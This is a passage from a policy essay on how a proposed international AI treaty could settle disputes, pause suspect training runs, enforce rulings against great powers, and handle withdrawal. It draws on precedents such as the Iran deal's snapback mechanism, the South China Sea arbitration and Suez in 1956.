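A dispute between Brazil and India would have two judges with no formal stake in it, though either power could still protect a friend. The draft provides no usable judge in the other two cases. It also provides none if Brazil complains that American inspectors are unfairly refusing it a training permit, because the United States would help decide whether its own inspectors had acted properly.

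Scher and colleagues cite the chemical treaty's dispute article as a model and mention that it encourages states to refer cases to the ICJ. Their own article does not provide for a court or arbitration. They may have thought outsiders would be too slow or would threaten secrecy, but those objections are much weaker when the dispute is about compensation than when it is about a military data centre.

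If Anyone Builds It's treaty sketch of September 2025, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same dispute article, but its council has fifteen members and decides by majority. It also lacks a recusal rule, though it has less need for one. If everyone votes, the accuser votes yes and the accused votes no, so the accuser needs seven of the other thirteen members. If both stand aside and the majority is counted among the thirteen, the accuser still needs seven. Recusal would therefore make the process look fairer without changing the number of votes needed from the other members. The sketch also deals better with stalled permits. A permit counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, and a state can appeal to the director or the council if the agency keeps extending the deadline.

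Forethought's draft treaty has no dispute clause, which is surprising in a plan modelled on Intelsat, whose permanent agreements sent legal disputes to arbitration. The project would distribute profits and own valuable patents and models, so its members would probably argue about money often. Enforcement goes to a vote weighted by equity, so the largest shareholder would have the most say in its own case. The draft does leave one contested question to a committee of experts, which can decide, if necessary, when the project has built AGI. That starts a five-year limit for negotiating permanent arrangements. The draft does not specify who appoints the committee.

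### A procedure for an AI treaty

Drafters could combine the parts that have worked elsewhere. In the table below, the deadlines for the accused's reply come from Scher and colleagues, and the other deadlines are suggestions.

| Time after the complaint | Step | If somebody refuses or is late |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | A duty judge decides whether to order interim measures | A deputy decides |
| 36 hours | The accused acknowledges the complaint | The case continues |
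| 3 days | Each disputant picks one judge from a standing list, and those two pick a third | The President of the ICJ picks within a day |
| 5 days | The accused explains itself | The judges may count silence against it |
| 12 days | Technical assessors report on the facts | The judges use the evidence they have |
| 21 days | The judges rule and publish reasons | The duty judge's order stays in force for one more week |

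A mediator could work while this timetable runs, but mediation should not pause it. The judges would serve in a personal capacity, and none could hear a case involving their own country, its close allies in the dispute or a recent employer. Such strict recusal rules would make it harder to find expert judges, because most people who understand the largest training runs are American or Chinese, or have worked for one of a handful of companies. The list might therefore contain few people who could follow the evidence without help.

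Technical assessors would help by reading the logs and testing whether the code did what the operator claimed, but they would not vote. Both disputants should see the assessors' report and have a day or two to answer it. Otherwise the assessors would in effect decide the case on evidence the disputants had not seen. Because assessors would also learn secrets worth stealing, the treaty could require them to work at the data centre and leave their notes there, though this would make their conclusions harder to check later.

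Three weeks is very short for a trial. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed about five weeks for a dispute between governments that already knew the subject well. Rushed judges will make more mistakes, and a small state with few lawyers will suffer more from the pace than the United States. A state should therefore be able to ask the same panel to reopen a ruling within, say, six months if new evidence appears. The ruling should stay in force in the meantime, unlike ICAO's ruling on MH17, though a state might then have to obey a mistaken ruling for months.

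### When to pause a run before the facts are clear

Interim measures matter more here than in most treaties because a large run could reach the draft's training limit in about 28 hours, while the accused has five days to reply. Even if a duty judge acted in twelve hours, a run that began when the complaint was filed would already be 43% complete.

The judge would have to act on little evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the complaint is justified, *H* the harm from letting a forbidden run continue and *C* the harm from pausing a lawful one. Pausing is better if *p* × *H* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, if *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*). If the judge thinks *H* is twenty times *C*, she should order a pause whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%.

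With so low a threshold, most pauses might stop lawful work, and a rival could exploit that. Twenty weak complaints a year, each causing a ten-day pause, would keep a data centre idle for 200 days. The treaty could make an accuser pay for a pause if the complaint fails, but a rich state might be willing to pay to delay a competitor, and the risk of having to pay might stop a poor state from complaining about a real danger. Requiring more evidence from a state after each failed request may be a better deterrent. The judge could also choose a milder order when a pause is unnecessary, such as preserving the logs or saving a copy of the model under seal at the site.

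### Who appoints the judges

A state cannot stop a case by refusing to name an arbitrator if the treaty lets someone else make the appointment. In 2013 the Philippines took China to arbitration over the South China Sea under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and China refused to take part. The Philippines named one of the five arbitrators, and the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea named the other four, including the one China was entitled to choose. The panel issued its award in 2016.

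The drawback is that a state can accuse the appointing official of bias. China complained that the tribunal's president was biased because he was Japanese and Japan has its own maritime dispute with China. An AI treaty should pass the task to the next most senior ICJ judge if the court's President comes from a disputing state or one of its allies.

The standing list needs the same protection, or a single government could empty it by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals body. Members could fill places by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and judges could stay in office until replaced. A majority that disliked all the candidates could then keep a sitting judge for years, but that is a smaller risk than having no judges.

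Washington and Beijing would probably still refuse to let three outsiders rule on a suspected military site. They might accept outside judges for permits, leaked secrets, damage and disputes between other members, and keep a private commission for accusations against each other. The procedure would cover most disputes but not those most likely to wreck the treaty. For those, the two powers would depend on their own intelligence, the secretariat's published findings and whatever their delegates could settle in private.

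## Enforcing a decision against a powerful member

When judges or a council rule against a state, that state may be able to veto enforcement of the ruling. In June 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Under the UN Charter, the winner of a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, and in July and again in October eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for compliance. The United States vetoed it both times. In November the General Assembly called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions, but American aid to the rebels continued.

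The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. Even a broader recusal rule might not have helped Nicaragua, because no government was going to force the United States to comply. Drafters therefore face a legal obstacle, the veto, and a physical one, the violator's strength. In 1946 Baruch wanted to remove the veto, and Acheson replied that the violator's strength would remain an obstacle.

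### How a veto can protect a penalty

Under a reverse veto, a penalty takes effect unless the council votes to stop it. Iran accepted one in July 2015, when it agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231, and the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) gives the text. The Council lifted its sanctions on the condition that any state in the deal could start a process to restore them, which soon became known as snapback.

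The deal had its own stages for handling a complaint, and the resolution added a thirty-day clock:

| Day | Step | If nobody settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A state complains to the Joint Commission, where all the participants sit | The complaint moves on after 15 days |
| 15 | Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both consider it | It moves on after another 15 days |
| 30 | The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | After 5 days the complainant can go to the Security Council |
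| 35 | The complainant notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" | The thirty-day clock starts |
| 45 | The Council's president must submit a draft to continue the relief, if no member has done so | The Council must vote before the clock runs out |
| 65 | The clock runs out | The old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time |

The participants could extend the first two stages by consensus, so 65 days was the usual minimum. The complainant could stop the countdown by telling the Council that the problem was resolved.

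The drafters kept the Council's voting rule and changed the question that members vote on:

| | Imposing new sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What members vote on | Whether to impose sanctions | Whether to continue the relief |
| What the draft needs | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto |
| If the draft fails | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| What an American, British or French veto does | Protects Iran | Restores the sanctions |
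| What a Russian or Chinese veto does | Protects Iran | Also restores the sanctions |

Once a participant in the Iran nuclear deal notified the Security Council of what it considered a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran from the sanctions, while any permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution, even if the other fourteen members supported it.

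The same resolution reversed the default for nuclear trade with Iran. If the Joint Commission recommended a sale, the sale went ahead unless the Council rejected it within five working days. Russia could therefore have protected Iran's supplies by vetoing the rejection.

### The clock runs out in 2025

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began exceeding the agreed limits on enrichment a year later. Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's complaint procedure in January 2020, but did not take the complaint to the Security Council for more than five years.

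By August 2025 the three governments were running out of time, because Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October. They offered to delay snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not satisfy the governments, so they notified the Council in a letter dated 28 August, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The process would take 30 of the 51 days left before the resolution expired.

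On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same vote. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September.

Both drafts got only four of the nine votes they needed, so they would have failed even if no member had a veto. If the Council had instead voted on new sanctions, and all nine opponents of relief had supported them, the sanctions would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China would have vetoed them. The reverse veto therefore made a difference in 2025 by stopping Russia and China from protecting Iran. The other three permanent members did not need to use their vetoes.

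### The dispute over whether the sanctions exist

Russia and China say that the sanctions never returned. They argue, among other things, that the governments that triggered snapback had lost the right to do so. In the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, Russia's representative says that the United States and the three European governments "stripped themselves of the right" by violating the deal. A more technical objection, in a document that the United Nations (2025) circulated, is that a complaint must start with the deal's own procedure.

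They also argue that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025, ending the Council's involvement. Iran still holds this view. In a letter of 2 December 2026, it told the Secretary-General that he no longer had a mandate to report on the resolution, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

In the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, an automatic transcript of a mid-2026 meeting, Britain replies that the three governments followed the resolution and that over sixty IAEA reports had documented Iran's nuclear escalation. France adds that the Council had voted clearly against continuing the relief.

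The wording favours the Europeans. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures, and under paragraph 11 the countdown to restoring sanctions starts when a participant notifies the Council of what it "believes" is significant non-performance. Under paragraph 9, the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have returned, so the argument about expiry works only if the trigger was invalid. The complaint about who broke the deal first is morally stronger, since Iran kept to the limits for a year after the United States left, but the text does not require a complainant to have kept its own promises.

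The United States had tried the same thing five years earlier and failed. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, it notified the Council of Iranian non-performance. It argued, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), that leaving a non-binding political deal could not remove a right that the resolution gave to "the United States" by name. Paragraph 10 of the resolution does name it as a participant, but thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including Britain and France, rejected the claim, and the Council's president declined to put a draft to the vote. The United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but almost no other country applied them.

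A sentence stating whether a state that leaves the agreement keeps its right to complain could have prevented the 2020 dispute. Another clause could have let the ICJ decide within the thirty days whether a notification was valid, with the penalty taking effect on schedule if the court had not ruled by then.

### How far states have applied the sanctions

The EU restored its sanctions on 29 September 2025, and Japan, Turkey and other states also froze Iranian assets. Russia and China do not accept that there are any UN sanctions for them to apply. It is hard to tell what most other governments have done, because the Security Council committee that should collect their reports had not met in the year after it was re-established, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

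The drafters had protected the sanctions from a veto but not the committee and staff needed to monitor them. Council members must agree on who chairs each committee, and in September 2026 they still had not agreed on a chair for this one. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that in April China and Russia had rejected all eight experts whom UN staff proposed for the monitoring panel. The panel had never had any members when the two states ended it that September by vetoing its renewal. Future drafters could make the Council's president the committee's default chair and have the experts chosen before any dispute arises.

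Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) lists the main sanctions as a freeze on Iranian assets abroad, a halt to arms deals and penalties for developing ballistic missiles. The UN sanctions never banned buying Iran's oil, most of which goes to China, so American sanctions on oil buyers probably hurt Iran more.

Iran has not become more cooperative since the sanctions returned. This is weak evidence that the sanctions don't work, because Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025 and again from February 2026, and nobody can separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the bombing.

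### What a reverse veto needs

Snapback requires a penalty that members have already agreed to and then suspended. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010 with Russian and Chinese votes, and in 2015 both powers accepted that those sanctions could return without their consent. The Council has never imposed sanctions on the United States or China, so it has none to suspend and later restore.

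Snapback also needs a state willing to trigger it. Seven states could in principle do so, including Iran itself. Russia, China and Iran were never likely to, and most members thought the United States had lost the right, so in practice there were three potential complainants. Having more of them makes it likelier that someone will act, rightly or wrongly. To illustrate with invented figures, if each independently had a 40% chance of acting on a real violation and a 5% chance of acting on an imaginary one, the chances that at least one of the three would act would be 78% and 14%.

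The three European states hesitated for years partly because they could carry out the threat only once. Iran had warned that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its side of the deal, and the resolution records the warning. The sanctions would also return all together, however small the breach. A treaty could instead suspend several penalties of different sizes, so that a complainant could restore a small one and still threaten to restore the larger ones.

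Finally, other states must obey. Comparing 2020 with 2025 suggests that this depends heavily on whether they accept the complainant's right to complain.

A reverse veto could help the two-member council in the draft by Scher and colleagues enforce its decisions. Once the secretariat certified a breach, the violator would lose its supply of new AI chips unless both the United States and China voted to keep the supply going. Neither country could then protect itself or an ally alone. The penalty would work against a country such as Brazil, and for a while against China, which still wants some foreign chips and chipmaking equipment. To threaten the United States, the treaty would need the support of countries that make products American companies cannot easily replace, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, which have no seats on the council.

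### Suspending rights and cutting off supplies

If a council cannot punish a member, the organisation may still be able to take away that member's vote, as the OPCW did with Syria. But a member may respond to a suspension by leaving. In June 1994 the IAEA's Board suspended most technical aid to North Korea, which quit the agency three days later.

A great power can also retaliate against a suspension by withholding money. In 2014 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, suspended Russia's voting rights over its annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its dues in 2017, which caused a large budget shortfall. The assembly restored Russia's rights in 2019, though Russia still held Crimea. The organisation expelled Russia in 2022, after the full invasion of Ukraine. A body that plans to suspend a large contributor should first secure reserves or other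 donors.

Suspending or expelling a UN member requires a recommendation from the Security Council, so any permanent member can block it. In October 1974 the United States, Britain and France vetoed South Africa's expulsion. The General Assembly had already refused to accept the credentials of South Africa's delegates, and in November its president ruled that they could not take part in its meetings, which did not require the Council's approval. South Africa remained a UN member and kept apartheid for nearly two more decades.

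Losing trade usually hurts a powerful member more than losing a vote. In November 2003 the WTO's appeals body ruled that American tariffs on steel were illegal. The European Union prepared to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and on 4 December President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs. He was also under pressure from American manufacturers that used steel. The United States could not veto the ruling, and the European Union was a large enough trading partner to make ignoring it expensive.

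Supply cut-offs work only if the target cannot buy elsewhere. After India's 1974 nuclear test, a 1978 American law led the United States to stop sending fuel to the reactors at Tarapur. France took over the supply a few years later. AI chips are harder to replace because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues rely on this in their proposed agreement, which would keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from states outside it.

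Even great powers depend on some imports. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed a truce in which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended some of its own restrictions. No council had authorised either side's pressure. A treaty could permit such pressure only after a certified breach, but a government might not want to reserve its best bargaining tool for enforcing an AI agreement.

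### The General Assembly after a veto

When a veto stops the Security Council from acting, members can take the matter to the General Assembly under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution. Nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours. The Council's decision to call one is procedural, so no state can veto it. The Assembly can recommend collective measures, including armed force where there has been a breach of the peace, but it can't order them.

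Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show how much enforcement depends on who is willing to act. Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal and vetoed ceasefire calls in the UN Security Council. On 2 November the General Assembly demanded a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. Two days later it called on the Soviet Union to stop its intervention in Hungary, by 50 votes to 8. British and French troops left Egypt before the end of December, but the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising and kept its troops in the country.

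American pressure explains most of the difference. Britain was losing its dollar reserves and needed an IMF loan, which the United States opposed until Britain agreed to withdraw. Nobody had similar leverage over Moscow. The General Assembly's vote on Suez probably made it easier for the United States to justify pressing two allies, and the Assembly's offer of UN peacekeepers gave those allies a less humiliating way out.

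After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, eleven Security Council members voted to send the matter to the General Assembly. On 2 March, the Assembly voted 141 to five, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia did not withdraw, and many of the 141 states never imposed sanctions, so even a lopsided vote is little guide to which states will bear the burden of enforcing it.

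When the Assembly debated the veto of the Iran panel in October 2026, supporters of the sanctions could have proposed that the Assembly create its own monitoring team, which would have needed at most a two-thirds vote. Such a team could publish evidence but could not compel a government to open its ports or records.

### When one state acts alone

A state that distrusts all these routes may use force. The attacks on Iran give some idea of what force can achieve. According to the Israeli news site Davar, Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no work to repair the bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. But the attackers bombed Iran again eight months after the first attack, and the enriched uranium is still unaccounted for. By mid-2026 the agency had also lost track of Iran's centrifuge production and judged that it could not recover that knowledge, according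 to a UN official in the United Nations transcript.

The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, with the United States voting in favour. In 2026 the United States was itself attacking Iran and could veto any resolution against it. Iran's representative complained that the Council had not acted and said that the "main aggressor" was a permanent member, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

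The draft by Scher and colleagues permits some attacks of this kind. If there is "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, any party may take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions", which can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The target can be a member, a state that never joined or a private group.

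The draft places several limits on this power:

- Except in emergencies, states must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
- The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to seize territory or resources or to change a government.
- It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, at the start or as soon as security permits.
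- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, the target verifiably gives up the hardware, or the attacker itself decides that the threat is over.
- The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards and can impose penalties if the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

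Scher and colleagues argue that states facing a threat of extinction would act whatever the treaty allowed. Writing this into the treaty should deter violators, and it lets the drafters set limits on such action that an unwritten threat would not have. The first point is persuasive, because a government that truly expected extinction would not wait for approval under the treaty.

However, the draft lets the attacker decide whether the evidence is credible. The later review does little to correct this, because the United States or China could block a finding against itself or a friend. The September 2025 sketch from If Anyone Builds It pairs the same clause with a council of fifteen that decides by majority, so a great power that attacked without good reason could lose the vote. The council would also report its review to the plenary, but the review would still come after the attack.

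The sketch also makes the attacker's case easier to prove. Any AI development that breaks the sketch's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." A company that slightly exceeded the training limit for a harmless purpose would therefore meet one condition for an attack, though the attacker would still need to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

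The drafts base this right on Article 51 of the UN Charter, under which a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In 1946, American officials similarly considered defining preparations for a bomb as an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run is very different from the usual examples. A state that joined the treaty would at least have accepted the wider definition of an armed attack, but a state that stayed out would not have, and its protection from attack under the Charter would override any agreement among the members.

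Drafters could require the secretariat to certify a breach before anyone used force. This would be a real safeguard when the suspected breach is a secret data centre that grows slowly, but a much weaker one when it is a run that takes 28 hours, because any attacker would claim the emergency exception.

The clause would also mainly affect weaker states. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war. They might try cyber sabotage, and Scher and colleagues cite the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. But the target could respond in kind and argue that its promise not to retaliate did not apply because the attack had not met the draft's conditions.

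### Leaving the treaty

A member that expects to lose a vote can leave. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, with one day of its three-month notice period left. On 10 January 2003, after expelling the IAEA's inspectors, it announced that it was leaving and had to wait only the one remaining day. Other governments disputed this, but even a new notice period would have ended by 10 April. The treaty's members have never formally agreed on whether North Korea left.

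The notice period was supposed to give the Security Council time to respond. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in February, and the Council met on 9 April but took no action, partly because China opposed it. The Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. Scher and colleagues cite these sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but concede that they did not stop North Korea's weapons programme.

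Powerful states rarely face any penalty for leaving an arms control agreement. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, using the treaty's withdrawal clause. Russia called this a mistake and did little else. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal without notice, because it was a political agreement with no withdrawal clause.

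Both AI drafts require a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, under supervision. After leaving, it can still be subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond anything they found in earlier treaties.

A long notice period is useful only if other states can control the departing state's hardware until it ends. A state that is leaving because it has lost interest in AI might surrender its hardware as required, but one that is leaving to build superintelligence would want to keep it. If that state stopped obeying the rules on the day it gave notice, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations during the twelve-month notice period, some 300 times the limit for a single training run.

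The rule also treats the two council members, the United States and China, differently from other countries. Under the November draft, hardware leaving a country must be placed under control that the Executive Council approves. If China gave notice of withdrawal, it would apparently keep its seat until it left, and could reject every destination for its chips. If France withdrew, Washington and Beijing would choose the arrangement for French chips. Drafters could fix part of this by ending a member's vote on its own withdrawal as soon as it gives notice.

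Scher and colleagues list stronger options they left out of the draft. The two powers could fit each other's chips with kill switches, move important data centres to third countries, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. The switches and licences would be only as secure as the chips, and a state that planned to leave would have years to look for flaws.

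### Can any voting rule bind a great power?

Acheson's claim was that no vote could make a great power obey, because nobody could arrest one. The cases here mostly support him on questions of war and security:

| Case | Could the target veto the decision? | Who could make refusal expensive? | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France at Suez, 1956 | No, in the Assembly | The United States | Withdrew |
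| Soviet Union in Hungary, 1956 | No, in the Assembly | Nobody | Stayed |
| United States in Nicaragua, 1986 | Yes, in the Council | Nobody | Continued |
| United States over steel, 2003 | No | The European Union | Lifted the tariffs |
| Russia in Ukraine, 2022 | Yes in the Council, no in the Assembly | Many states, in part | Continued |

Removing the veto was not enough to secure compliance, since the Soviet Union in 1956 and Russia in 2022 ignored votes that they could not veto. The targets complied when another power could hurt them and they could bear what they had to give up. Dropping a steel tariff, for example, is far easier for a president than abandoning a war. But a few chosen cases cannot prove a rule, and Britain and France were already weaker than the two superpowers in 1956.

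An AI treaty would require concessions on both minor matters and vital security interests. The United States might well accept an adverse ruling on a delayed permit or a damages claim. But if it believed its future security depended on a forbidden AI system, no voting threshold on the council would restrain it, and the other members would have to rely on its need for Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips.

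Yet Russia and China have acted as if the vote on Iran matters. They could have ignored the sanctions and let the committee meet. Instead, they have kept it without a chair, rejected its experts, vetoed its panel and forced votes on the Council's agenda that they knew they would lose. They seem to think it is worth considerable effort to deny that the rule exists. That would be harder to deny if Resolution 2231 had named someone to decide whether a complaint was valid.
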